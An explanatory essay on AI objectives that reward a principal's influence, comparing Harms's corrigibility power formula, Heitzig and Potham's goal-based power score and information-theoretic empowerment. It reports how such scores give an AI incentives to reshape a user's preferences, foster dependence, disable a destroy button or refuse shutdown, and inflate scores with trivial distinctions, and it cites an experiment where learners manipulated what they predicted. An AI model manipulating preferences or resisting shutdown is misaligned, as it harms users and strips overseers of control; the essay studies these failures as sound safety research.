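# Preference manipulation incentives in objectives that maximize a principal's influence

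## What it means to reward an AI for its principal's influence

Some proposals for safe AI reward a system for how much influence the person it serves has, meaning how much difference that person's choices make to the world. Designers like the idea because they don't have to write down everything people care about, and because a system with this goal seems to have good reason to take orders and accept correction. But a person's influence depends partly on what they want, which an AI can change.

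Suppose an assistant orders dinner for a user, Alice, and its score is the gap, by her own ratings, between the best and worst orders she could place. She rates every dish on the menu between 48 and 52 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the gap is at most four points. The assistant can raise its score a little by making sure she gets the dish she asks for, but it can raise it far more by changing her preferences. If a few weeks of well-chosen conversation leave her loving one dish (100) and hating another (0), the gap grows to 100 points, 25 times the earlier maximum, although the menu and the kitchen are the same and Alice has gained nothing she would have asked for.

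Alice is the assistant's *principal*, the person or group whom an AI should serve and who may correct it. Her *values* are what she wants, written as a function that gives each outcome a number, like the 48s and 52s above. An *outcome* is whatever those numbers rate, which here is the dish that arrives. An *action* is something she deliberately does to affect outcomes, such as placing an order. Her private thoughts and facial expressions do not count as actions. The AI's *policy* is the rule that determines its response to every situation it might meet. Its *objective* is the number its designers want it to maximize. An *influence score* is an objective that measures how much the principal's choices determine outcomes. An objective contains an *incentive* for a behavior if that behavior would raise the score, whether or not any system has learned to behave that way. For example, the dinner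 assistant's objective contains an incentive to sharpen Alice's tastes.

### The causal graph

One picture of what causes what serves for all the scores that follow. It comes from Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Harms uses it in the series of essays that opens with *0. CAST* (2024), where the letters stand for "corrigibility as singular target" and corrigibility means, roughly, an AI's readiness to let people correct it. The main line of the graph runs like this:

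environment → values → actions → outcomes

The environment is everything upstream of the principal's values, including Alice's upbringing, the restaurants nearby, and the AI's policy. The arrow from the environment to her values covers influences such as advertising, argument or, at the extreme, brainwashing. Two more arrows run from the environment, one directly to actions and one directly to outcomes. The environment can affect Alice's actions whatever her values are. She cannot order if her phone is dead, for example, and many people will press a single large button on a screen regardless of what they want. It can also affect what happens after she orders, because cooks can make mistakes and an assistant can swap one dish for another.

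The AI is upstream of Alice, even though it responds to her order, because its policy is already in place when she speaks. A policy is a plan for every contingency ("if she asks for soup, bring soup").

Harms's graph also has an arrow directly from values to outcomes. Suppose the assistant learns to read Alice's face and brings whatever she is craving, no matter what she orders. She gets what she wants, but her orders no longer have any effect, so Harms counts her as powerless. A designer who only wanted Alice to have her favorite dinner would see nothing wrong with this assistant.

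The graph is simplified to a single round. A real principal acts repeatedly, and what the assistant does today can affect what Alice wants next month. A fuller graph repeats the values and actions at each time step, so it has more points where an AI can influence values.

### Counterfactuals

Measuring influence requires asking what would have happened if one thing had been different. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this in *Agent Incentives* with a procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each node in the graph has a rule that determines its value from the nodes pointing to it and some chance factors. To pose a counterfactual, one replaces one node's rule with a new value, keeps all other rules and chance factors the same, and works out the consequences along the arrows. Suppose Alice wanted soup, ordered it and got it. In the counterfactual, her values are changed so that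 she wants curry, and she orders curry on the same evening, with the same cook and the same assistant. Her values had influence over her dinner if curry comes, but not if she still gets soup.

Setting a principal's values by hand, instead of by the rule that normally determines them, distinguishes influence from mere agreement. In a case much like one Harms describes, an assistant rolls a die each evening to choose a dish, then persuades Alice to want that dish before serving it. What she wants matches what she gets every night, but she has no influence over the dinner, because the die would choose the same dish if her values were set to something else. Anyone who observed only the match would wrongly conclude that her wishes determine the dinner.

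Influence scores depend on counterfactuals about the principal, such as what would have happened if Alice had wanted something else. Detecting whether the assistant shaped her tastes requires a separate counterfactual about the AI, namely what Alice would have wanted if the assistant had done nothing. Without this second counterfactual, the score is the same whether Alice always hated fish or the assistant taught her to hate it.

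Everitt and colleagues also give a graphical test for whether an AI system could have an incentive to control a variable. They prove that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a path runs from the system's decision through the variable to its reward. In their example, a recommender system is rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks, so the graph allows an incentive to control the opinions. The dinner assistant fits the same pattern because its policy affects Alice's values, and her values enter the score. Everitt and colleagues note that the test requires the designer to know the causal relations already and doesn't show how strong one incentive is relative to another. Comparing strengths requires the formula for the particular score. Some formulas measure the principal's power, meaning how much better things turn out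 by some set of values when she acts on those values than when she acts on others drawn at random. Others measure how many bits of information her actions can carry into the later state of the world.

### The case for influence objectives

The obvious alternative is to give the AI human values directly. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) argues against this because human values are tacit, vary with context and keep changing. It adds that an AI whose goal is even slightly wrong has reason to resist shutdown and deceive its overseers.

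An AI can be rewarded for people's influence without knowing or guessing their goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026) design such an AI in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. It needs a model of how the world works and a model of how people would act given a goal. For example, it needs to predict how Alice would order if she wanted soup and how she would order if she wanted curry, but it doesn't need to know which she wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same idea to programming, with an assistant that fills in predictable code and leaves design decisions to the programmer, without trying to infer the programmer's goal.

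Some theory supports the hope that more influence leaves people better off. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an assistant that maximizes a long-horizon measure of a person's influence also guarantees that person a minimum average reward. The average is taken over a range of goals the person might have had, all assumed to be equally likely, so people with particular goals could still do badly.

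The larger hope is that this kind of reward would make an AI corrigible. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goals. Most goals fail this test because an AI will usually achieve its present goal better if it keeps pursuing it. A half-trained system may therefore have reason to resist further training. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as a more modest target than all of human morality, since the AI only has to remain open to correction when it goes wrong.

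Harms and Potham use the word more broadly. Harms thinks that obedience, caution, transparency, low impact and willingness to be shut down all come from one simple property, and that an AI should have that property as its only ultimate goal. Potham and Harms describe this goal as empowering the principal to guide, correct and control the system. One of their examples shows how this leads to obedience. An AI that cares only about its principal's power will draw cats when told to, even though the pictures give nobody more power, because giving orders is one of the ways the principal corrects the AI, and ignoring even one order would weaken that control. In another example, the principal tells the AI to throw out all the food in the pantry, and the AI gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Many people would approve, but Potham and Harms consider this a failure because the AI acted on a goal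 of its own.

Harms argues that such a system might also survive some mistakes in how it is built. An AI that wants to make paperclips will protect that goal from its designers, but a nearly corrigible AI might help them make it more corrigible, and its remaining flaws would shrink over successive rounds of correction.

A corrigible AI does what its principal says, and Harms regards misuse by bad principals as a grave danger. Corrigibility also removes less of the need to specify human values than it first appears to, because an AI that must avoid disturbing Alice's values needs a fair idea of what they are, even if no designer wrote them down in advance. Harms has since added a note to *0. CAST* saying that the formal measure of corrigibility "failed catastrophically", and has grown more doubtful that nearly corrigible systems would drift toward full corrigibility, but still thinks corrigibility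 is the right target. Potham and Harms offer a research plan but no results yet. According to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *Why Teaching AI Right from Wrong Could Get Everyone Killed*, a podcast interview with Harms, almost nobody had tried the agenda in practice by October 2025, and there were no benchmarks, training runs or papers. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to follow instructions and to ask for confirmation before irreversible steps, and they derive the requests for confirmation in a small worked model. They present several of their other predictions as hypotheses, without formal analysis.

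### Three faults

An influence score can reward an AI for changing what the principal wants, as happened to Alice. It can also reward the AI for making outcomes depend on arbitrary choices. For example, if taking the left or the right stairs decided whether Alice kept her savings, her choices would matter enormously without doing her any good. Finally, it can reward the AI for making the principal dependent on it, because the score measures what she can achieve with the AI's help, not what she could achieve alone.

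When a person's power depends on the AI, maximizing the score can make the AI less corrigible, even though corrigibility is what made the score attractive. In one of Heitzig and Potham's worked cases, a person can pause or destroy the AI, and has less power whenever it is out of action. For most parameter values, the AI disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless pauses or destruction are too likely, or the person would lose too much power without its help.

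### Incentives and behavior

So far, the objection to Alice's assistant concerns its objective. Whether a real system trained on that objective would try to change her tastes is a separate, empirical question. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides useful terms for separating the two. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

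The researchers built a small test of whether a program would learn to influence what it has to predict. The program predicts two numbers that scatter around zero, so the right answer is zero for both. But predicting above 0.5 for one number stops the other from varying on the next round, which makes it easier to predict. Ordinary gradient descent, the standard method of training by many small corrections, did not lead the program to use this shortcut. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. With this loop, the learners could fail the test badly, although the measure of error had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The simulation had some drift built in, so the result concerns how much the training method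 adds.

A designer who tests an assistant and sees no manipulation has learned something about that assistant under that training, but the objective may still contain an incentive to manipulate. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner can fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks capacity, has trained too little or has not stumbled on the behavior, and a stronger successor may not have these limits. Likewise, finding the incentive in an objective does not show that any particular system trained on it manipulates.

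Even if nothing in the score rewarded the assistant for changing Alice's tastes, it could still change them by accident. An incentive to *preserve* her tastes is a separate option, but Krueger and colleagues think it is often the worse choice, because people also change their minds when they hear good arguments or new evidence, and an AI should not hinder that.

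## Writing the score as power over possible goals

Alice may get her favorite dinner because the assistant obeys her, or because it happens to serve everyone that dish. To tell these cases apart, Harms compares the dinners she gets when she acts on her own values with those she would get if she acted on values picked at random. Heitzig and Potham add up the goals she could attain, giving more weight to those she could attain reliably.

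### Harms's local power

Harms starts with one environment, x, and one set of values, v, and calls the result *local* power because it holds only for that pair. Fixing the environment also fixes how the die lands, so the assistant that picks Alice's dinner by rolling a die gets no credit.

The calculation also needs a second set of values, v′. It comes from a *reference distribution*, Q, which is a list of possible values with weights that the designer fixes in advance. The steps are:

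1. Pick an action a that Alice would take if her values were v.
2. Find the outcome d that follows from this action if her true values are v′.
3. Pick an action a′ that she would take if her values were v′, and find the outcome d′ that follows from it, again with v′ as her true values.
4. Rate both outcomes by v and subtract the second rating from the first.

Repeating this for every v′ in Q, and for every way that chance could fall, gives two averages:

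local power(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here E is the average, P is the AI's model of the world, A stands for actions and D for outcomes. The action a is drawn from P(A | x, v) and the outcome d from P(D | x, v′, a). Likewise, a′ is drawn from P(A | x, v′) and d′ from P(D | x, v′, a′).

Step 2 is unusual because Alice orders like a pizza lover although her true values, which may show on her face, are a cake lover's. If pizza comes, her order caused it, but if cake comes, the kitchen was responding to something else. Harms describes this as checking whether the world would still look good if the action had been a mistake.

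The second average is the *baseline term*, which represents what would have happened if the principal had chosen otherwise. It measures how well the pizza lover's values are satisfied when the person ordering doesn't hold those values and the order doesn't reflect them.

Harms wants Q to give more weight to simpler value functions. Equal weights would be more natural, but the number of possible functions is usually infinite. Harms also considered using the AI's estimate of what Alice wants, but rejected this because the AI could then raise the score by changing her values.

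All value functions share one range, since otherwise those with the largest numbers would dominate the average. But Harms does not rescale each function so that its best outcome gets the top rating and its worst gets the bottom one, because that would assume Alice cares only about dinner. If she rates every dish between 48 and 52, the choice of dish matters little to her, and her local power over dinner should be small.

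### Queen Alice

In Harms's worked example, Alice is a queen whose servants bring her one of three foods. On a scale from −100 to 100, she rates broccoli −50, cake 10 and pizza 80. Under the reference distribution, each food's rating is equally likely to be any whole number in that range. Alice orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the other foods 5% of the time. Her careless servants ignore her facial expressions. They bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time.

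Pizza arrives if she orders it and they get it right (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63), or if she orders something else and they bring pizza by mistake (0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015). That makes 64.5%, which leaves 17.75% each for cake and broccoli. The first average is therefore

0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 + 0.1775 × (−50) = 44.5

In the baseline term, the queen has random values and is equally likely to favor any of the foods, so each food is equally likely to arrive. The expected value by Alice's ratings is (80 + 10 − 50) / 3, or about 13.3. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31, which is roughly 16% of the full 200-point range.

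If the servants always bring what she orders, the first average rises to 70. It falls short of 80 only because she sometimes orders the wrong thing. The baseline term stays at 13.3, so her local power rises to about 56.7.

Now suppose that the servants read Alice's face and bring her favorite food regardless of what she orders. Her real dinners improve, since she gets pizza every evening. But in step 2 the servants see the face of someone with values v′ and bring that person's favorite, as they do in step 3. Both averages are 13.3, so Alice's local power is zero.

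Local power is also zero if the AI breaks the earlier link in the chain, from values to actions. In reply to a reader, Harms considers an AI that makes Alice order pizza regardless of what she wants, because pizza is the easiest food to provide. The action is then "pizza, please" in both terms, so they cancel. The score can also be negative. If the servants spitefully bring one of the two foods that Alice did not order, the first average drops to −15 and her local power drops to about −28.

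Harms gave up an earlier definition, which compared Alice's action with doing nothing, because of the face-reading servants. Suppose the servants wait until she does anything, even cough, and then bring whatever she craves. Acting gets her pizza, worth 80, and doing nothing gets her a random food, worth 13.3. The earlier definition would give her 66.7 points, even though it makes no difference which action she takes. That is more than the 56.7 she would get with servants who obey every order. The final formula compares one action with another, so she gets no credit just for acting.

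### From local power to empowerment

So far the score has used Alice's own ratings. To get *power*, Harms averages local power over every v in the reference distribution:

power(x) = average of local power(x, v) over all v in Q

Both v and v′ now come from Q, so the formula no longer depends on what Alice really wants. Harms does not calculate this average for the queen, but it follows from the same numbers. When Q generates three ratings at random, the best averages about 50.2, the middle one 0 and the worst −50.2. The baseline term averages zero. With careless servants, power is 0.645 × 50.2 − 0.1775 × 50.2, or about 23.5. With fully obedient servants it is about 42.7, and with face readers it is still zero.

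*Empowerment*, in Harms's sense, is what the AI adds to power. (Information theorists use the same word for a different quantity.) The AI averages power over the environments that it expects under its policy, π, and subtracts the same average under the *null policy*, π₀, in which it does nothing:

empowerment(π) = E[power under π] − E[power under π₀]

If the queen's servants would be careless without the AI, and the AI trains them to obey every order, its empowerment score is 42.7 − 23.5, or about 19.2.

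The score now subtracts two terms. The null-policy term is the same for every policy the AI might choose, so on its own it sets the zero point without changing how policies rank. The zero point matters once a designer multiplies empowerment by something else, as Harms does with a factor that shrinks when the AI changes the principal's values. The baseline term inside power does depend on the AI's policy, so the AI can raise its score by lowering that term. This flaw later led Harms to discard the formula.

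Before finding the flaw, Harms used the formula to argue that a powerful AI would accept shutdown. In the simplest case, the AI acts, the principal acts, and the AI responds. Even if the AI is almost certain that the principal wants it switched off, it doesn't shut down at the first step, because it could then no longer respond to any other order, and the score includes other values the principal might have, however unlikely. Instead, it helps the principal express a wish and waits. If the principal then orders it to shut down, it obeys, because obeying makes the principal's actions matter. Harms called this almost a victory, but not a complete one, because the AI in the example never does any useful work before it shuts down.

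To cover an AI that works first and stops later, Harms gave the principal separate values and actions at each moment and averaged the scores over time. But under this formula, an early order to turn everything into paperclips keeps its full weight forever, even if the principal later changes their mind. The AI might also refuse to shut down because the principal could have a use for it later. Evidence that the principal will not want it later makes no difference, since the formula draws future values from Q as well. Harms suggested putting most of the weight on the present, based on the AI's best guess of the time, but offered this only as a starting point.

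Harms advised from the start against training an AI on such formulas, calling them wrong, incomplete and impossible to compute at scale. A training process would have to approximate them, and Harms thought an AI would do better to imitate well-chosen examples of corrigible behavior. Potham and Harms nevertheless include a formal measure among their five proposed training methods, and cite Harms's formula for it. In their plan, AI agents learn to maximize the measure by interacting with simulated principals. The successful runs then become training examples for language models, and the agents' learned estimates of the measure serve as an extra reward.

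### Counting the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states of the world, instead of using ratings. A person attains a goal by reaching any state in the set. For example, the goal "pizza tonight" contains every state in which Alice has pizza tonight. The list of possible goals must cover every state the world could be in. A first version of the score appeared in 2025, and the August 2026 revision derives most of the score's form from explicit requirements, or axioms.

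The first quantity in the score is Alice's *capability* to attain each goal g, written C(g). It is 1 if she has attained the goal, and 0 if the world has reached a final state without it. Otherwise, it is γₕ times her average capability one step later, where γₕ is a number between 0 and 1. The AI computes that average from its model of what Alice would do if g were her goal, what other people would do, and what it would do itself. C(g) is therefore the probability that she attains the goal, discounted for delay. If γₕ is 0.9 and she is certain to succeed in three steps, C(g) is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

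The discount accounts for goals that can become irrelevant while a person waits. The axioms also allow more complicated formulas, but Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one for practical reasons.

The next step combines all the goals into one number for the person:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Σ means a sum over all possible goals. Heitzig and Potham call the result individual power, but "individual score" is less confusing because Harms's power is a different quantity. Someone who can bring about any one of k goals with certainty and without delay has a score of log₂ k bits, so eight such goals give three bits.

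With the logarithm, scores for independent areas of life add together. If Alice can choose any of four dinners and any of eight films, she has 32 combinations, or five bits, which is two bits for dinner plus three for the film.

The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals that Alice can attain reliably. With ζ = 1, two goals she is certain to attain would sum to 2, and so would four goals she can attain with probability 0.5 each. With ζ = 2, the certain goals still sum to 2, which is one bit, while the uncertain ones sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is zero bits. This weighting also means that if Alice can attain each of two goals with probability 0.5, the AI can raise her score by changing the probabilities to 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The axiom behind the exponent explicitly counts this shift as a gain, even though Alice is worse off if she has the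 second goal.

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical around zero. If the queen's three foods are the only goals and she always gets the one she chooses, her score is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If the same food arrives every evening no matter what she does, her score is zero. If the food is random no matter what she does, each goal has probability one third, and her score is about −1.58 bits. They interpret the first case as the person having all the power and the last as nature having all of it, and only ζ = 2 puts the two equally far from zero.

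The same exponent, ζ, affects how many choices the AI offers. A person who sometimes errs finds it harder to pick the right item from a long menu. In a worked example, Heitzig and Potham use β for how strongly the person favors better options, and find that the best menu has about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1) items. If β is 2, the person picks the better of two items 88% of the time, and the AI should offer about six items when ζ is 2 and about three when ζ is 3.

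Choosing the list of goals is harder for the designer. If the list contains twenty kinds of pizza and one cake, the score mostly measures control over pizza toppings. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a bad list can distort the score, and that someone could manipulate it. One remedy they suggest is to treat each possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But the designer, or the process that trains the AI's model of the world, still determines how finely the world is divided into states.

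### People, time and uncertainty

Harms's formula has a single principal. Heitzig and Potham want an AI that serves whole populations, and their main worry is that some people will lose what power they have. They combine the individual scores of everyone alive at a given moment into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

where the sum now runs over people. The term for each person shrinks as that person's score grows, so those with the least power dominate the sum, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly. If ξ is 1 and two people have one bit each, or one free choice between two options, no gain for one of them can make up for the other's loss of that bit. If ξ is 2, not even unlimited gains for three other people can make up for it.

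Every additional person adds a positive term to the sum and so lowers P, even if that person is well off. Only someone with infinite power would leave P unchanged. Other things being equal, the formula therefore favors a smaller population. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population size to arise when the AI operates on a very large scale.

The last formula combines P over future moments u, starting from the present moment t, and over the ways the future might go:

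L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^(u−t) · 2^(−η·P(u)))^ρ]

The score penalizes uneven power over time. With η (eta) and ρ (rho) both at 1 and almost no discount, two moments at 2 bits each give L = 1, while one moment at 1 bit and another at 3 bits give about 0.68, although both total 4 bits. The axioms also allow versions that are indifferent to swings in power and to uncertainty, or that favor them. Heitzig and Potham choose the averse versions because they want the AI to reduce both.

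The AI takes actions with higher L more often, to a degree set by βᵣ, rather than always taking the action with the highest L. One reason for this restraint is that the formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and an AI that maximized the score might do great damage to whatever the formula leaves out. Errors in the AI's model of the world are another reason.

| Parameter | Allowed values | Effect of a larger value |
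|---|---|---|
| γₕ | between 0 and 1 | Goals that take longer to attain count for more |
| ζ | above 1 | Reliably attainable goals count for more |
| ξ | above 0 | The people with the least power get more protection |
| γᵣ | between 0 and 1 | Power in the far future counts for more |
| η | above 0 | Swings in power over time cost more |
| ρ | above 0 | Uncertainty costs more (a value of 1 allows step-by-step computation) |
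| βᵣ | above 0 | The AI takes the best-scoring action more consistently |

### What each score needs, and what it subtracts

The queen's dinner shows where the two approaches differ. The table below gives Alice's local power by Harms's formula and her individual score with ζ = 2, counting only the three foods as goals and ignoring delay.

| What the servants do | Local power (points) | Individual score (bits) |
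|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 31.2 | 0.32 |
| Always bring what she orders | 56.7 | 1.28 |
| Read her face and ignore her orders | 0 | 1.58, if expressions count as actions |
| Always bring pizza | 0 | 0 |
| Bring a random food | 0 | −1.58 |

Both scores reward obedience, but they differ most clearly on the face readers. Harms tests what happens when Alice's order conflicts with her values, and finds that her order has no effect. The individual score includes no such test, because it only records whether someone with a given goal attains it. If the AI's model treats a hungry look as one of Alice's actions, the face readers get the highest possible score. A designer who uses this score and wants people to stay in charge through deliberate orders has to build that requirement into the model's list of actions.

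The last two rows also differ, although Alice has no say in either kitchen and her local power is zero in both. An AI could raise her individual score by 1.58 bits by replacing the random kitchen with one that always serves pizza. With a full list of goals, where the present state counts as one she has already attained, no score falls below zero, but the predictable kitchen still scores higher. This follows from the preference for reliability and means that part of the score measures order in the world, whether or not the person created it.

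Both formulas require the AI to know a great deal about Alice, even if it doesn't need to know her actual values. For Harms's score, it must predict what she would do under every set of values in Q, and what would happen if she acted on one set while having another. For the rival score, its predictions must include the mistakes she would make in pursuing each goal. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI could adopt a convenient but wrong model of human behavior and so overestimate people's abilities. Harms's score depends on the AI's predictions of Alice's behavior in the same way.

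Harms's value functions can express how much better pizza is than cake, while a goal is either attained or not. The individual score also weights every goal on the list equally, whereas Harms gives simpler values more weight. Heitzig and Potham mention that the AI could learn weights from a person's behavior, which would make it more like an ordinary assistant that tries to work out what its user wants.

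Unlike Harms, who subtracts once for other values and once for the null policy, Heitzig and Potham subtract nothing. The minus signs in P and L only reverse the minus signs in the exponents, and each score rises whenever anyone's chance of attaining any goal rises and the rest stays the same. The AI therefore can't improve its score by making a comparison case worse. Heitzig and Potham use a comparison only in a variant that they describe but do not analyze. In that variant, the AI mainly helps its current principal and uses the score as a limit. It may take an action only if it expects long-term human power to be at least as great as if power stayed at today's level forever.

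## Writing the score as information, and how it can be inflated

Harms's score requires a list of possible values, and Heitzig and Potham's requires a list of possible goals. A score based on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, requires neither. It treats Alice's actions as the message sent and the later state of the world as the message received, and measures in bits how much of the message gets through. An AI can raise this score in several ways that don't benefit Alice.

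### From bits to capacity

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely dishes takes three such questions, or three bits. Uncertainty is smaller when some answers are likelier than others, and the general formula for it is

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

H is called the *entropy*, and the sum runs over the probabilities p of the possible answers. If Alice orders soup and curry equally often, her order has one bit of entropy. If she orders soup 90% of the time and curry the rest, it has only 0.47 bits, because a waiter who guesses "soup" is usually right.

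*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For Alice's action A and the later state of the world S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows her action. Suppose she is equally likely to order any of four dishes, and the kitchen always brings what she orders. Someone who didn't hear the order has two bits of uncertainty about her plate, and someone who heard it has none, so the mutual information is two bits. If the kitchen picks dishes at random, hearing the order doesn't help, and the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if the kitchen only ever serves soup, since nobody was uncertain to begin with.

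Mutual information is also zero when the kitchen is perfectly obedient but Alice orders soup every night. Her orders never vary, so they carry no information, although she could have had anything on the menu. *Channel capacity* avoids this problem by taking the largest value that mutual information could have:

C = max I(A; S)

The maximum is over all probability distributions Alice could use to choose her actions, including ones she would never use. If she can reliably bring about any of k different outcomes, the capacity is log₂ k bits. Two outcomes give one bit, four give two bits, and a thousand give about ten bits.

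For Queen Alice, whose servants bring one of three foods, full obedience gives a capacity of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Careless servants, who get the order right 70% of the time, leave 1.18 bits of uncertainty about the food, so the capacity drops to 0.40 bits. Spiteful servants, who always bring one of the two foods she did not order, leave one bit of uncertainty, so the capacity is 0.58 bits. The spiteful servants score higher than the careless ones because her order rules out one food for certain, even though that is the food she asked for. Harms's formula, in contrast, gives the spiteful servants a negative score.

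When each action has only one possible result, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. When chance plays a part, the standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut published in 1972. It starts with a guess, such as equal probability for every action. It then measures how much each action's outcomes differ from the average over all actions, and raises the probability of the actions that differ most. It repeats these steps until the answer stops changing. This works for small problems, but the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. A person with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ sequences to choose from.

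### From an animal's options to a person's

*Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, introduced capacity as a measure of influence. They were looking for one quantity that any organism could usefully seek. More sugar helps a bacterium, higher status helps a chimpanzee and more money helps a person, and each brings more options. Their measure is the capacity from a sequence of n actions to what the organism senses n steps later. They summarized the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

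In one simulation, a creature on a grid makes four moves and then senses its position relative to a signal source. Klyubin and colleagues let its sensor evolve, with at most 20 possible readings. Close to the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits (log₂ 20), so the creature could bring about every reading. At the farthest starting point it gave 2.81 bits, equivalent to seven readings, because four moves no longer made much difference.

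In that work, each creature's score concerned its own options. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot should also maximize the capacity from a human partner's actions to what that person senses later. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot harm the robot. The person's capacity is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot would go there without instructions. It would also avoid standing right next to the person, where it would be in the way. Salge and Polani add two more quantities. The robot's own capacity serves as a stand-in for self-preservation, and the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can affect it.

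The spread of choices that achieves the maximum only serves to score a situation. Salge and Polani point out that an agent that maximizes its capacity may choose to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but it won't jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom. They also warn that the result depends on how far ahead the robot looks. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet, but it would count a restriction whose benefits come years later only as a loss.

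In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a method for training assistants and tried it with real users. Their example is a robot that can open four doors for a person. One door is too small to get through and two lead to the same place. Capacity counts the different places the person can reach, so opening all four doors adds nothing to opening the right two.

Exact capacity takes too long to compute while a person waits, so Du and colleagues' user study instead measured the spread of final states in randomly simulated futures. This shortcut assumes that noise is small and the same everywhere. Otherwise, noise, which the person does not control, also spreads out the final states and looks like influence.

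### Effective empowerment and average reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* takes another way around the computation. Its score, *effective empowerment*, uses mutual information under the person's actual behavior instead of the maximum over all possible behavior, because an assistant can only observe what the person really does. At each time t, the score takes the mutual information between the person's action and a state at a randomly chosen later time. It then adds these amounts up, with less weight on later ones:

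E = average of Σ γᵗ · I(action at t; later state | state at t)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets both the weights and how far ahead the later state is on average. If γ is 0.9, the average is ten steps.

The theorem that links this score to human welfare is

average reward ≥ (e / β) · √E

where e is about 2.72. If effective empowerment quadruples, the guaranteed reward doubles. Here β describes how reliably the person favors better actions. The person takes each action with a probability proportional to e raised to β times the action's value, so someone with β near zero acts almost at random.

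The proof needs four assumptions:

- The person chooses in the way just described.
- The person's wishes are spread evenly over all possible states of the world, so no state is likelier to matter than any other.
- Given enough time, the person can reach every state, which leaves out permanent losses.
- γ is close enough to 1, which means that the score looks very far ahead.

A single action has no effect in the very long run, so today's order and a dinner in the distant future can be related only because both reflect what Alice wants. Her actions therefore carry at most as much information about the distant future as about her goal. Someone who chooses with a given β reveals much about a goal only if pursuing it brings a high reward, so a high score implies a high average reward.

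Oddly, the first step captures what Alice's actions reveal about her, not what they cause. If Alice orders soup tonight because she loves soup, her order helps predict next month's dinner without affecting it. Klyubin and colleagues had pointed out the underlying difference: mutual information is symmetric, so it does not measure causation, while capacity assumes full control over the actions and is causal.

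The guarantee assumes that Alice's wishes are spread evenly, so it treats control over a lamp's exact color as worth as much to her, on average, as control over her medical treatment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges the related danger that maximizing someone's influence may conflict with what that person wants. For example, having a child limits where a couple can travel on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children for that reason.

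### Trivial distinctions and amplified details

Suppose an assistant can install a lamp panel with 1,024 colors in Alice's hospital room, or it can let her choose between two treatments. The panel scores log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, and the choice of treatment scores 1 bit. With both, she has 11 bits. The assistant could then take away her choice of treatment and replace the panel with one that has 4,096 colors, which would raise her score to 12 bits. The choice of treatment would count for 1 bit even if her life depended on it, because capacity depends on whether outcomes differ and not on how much the difference matters.

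Klyubin and colleagues, who invented the measure, knew about this property and valued it. They describe a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash and see it. Maximizing capacity would preserve both its eyes and its flash, whether or not the flash is useful. They considered the measure's greatest strength to be that nobody has to assign meaning to what the creature senses and does. That makes sense for a general theory of how organisms adapt, but an assistant that serves a particular person needs to know which differences matter to that person.

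Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct cases in which a person could have either of two interfaces. One serves the person's possible goals as well as any interface could. The other controls only details that are irrelevant to every goal, but its capacity can be higher by an arbitrarily large amount.

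A designer can limit the problem by choosing which outcomes count. Salge and Polani observe that selecting sensors means deciding which distinctions are relevant. For example, a robot that models only a person's position will protect the person's freedom of movement and nothing else. If the model leaves out the color of the lamp, the panel scores zero. But the designer then has to specify what matters in a person's life, and the measure was attractive mainly because it seemed to avoid that task.

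An AI can also raise capacity by distinguishing more of Alice's actions. Capacity cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of different actions she can take, so four possible orders allow at most two bits. If the assistant's model also distinguishes eight ways of putting down the menu, she has 32 different actions (four orders times eight ways), which allow up to five bits. To gain the extra three bits, the assistant only has to give each way of putting down the menu a different consequence, such as which of eight people gets the next free table.

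Alice doesn't need to know about any of this, because the maximum in the definition covers everything she could do, including deliberately using a code that nobody has told her about. Salge and Polani state that the calculation ignores how well a robot's responses match a person's actions. The robot extends the person's influence simply by responding consistently.

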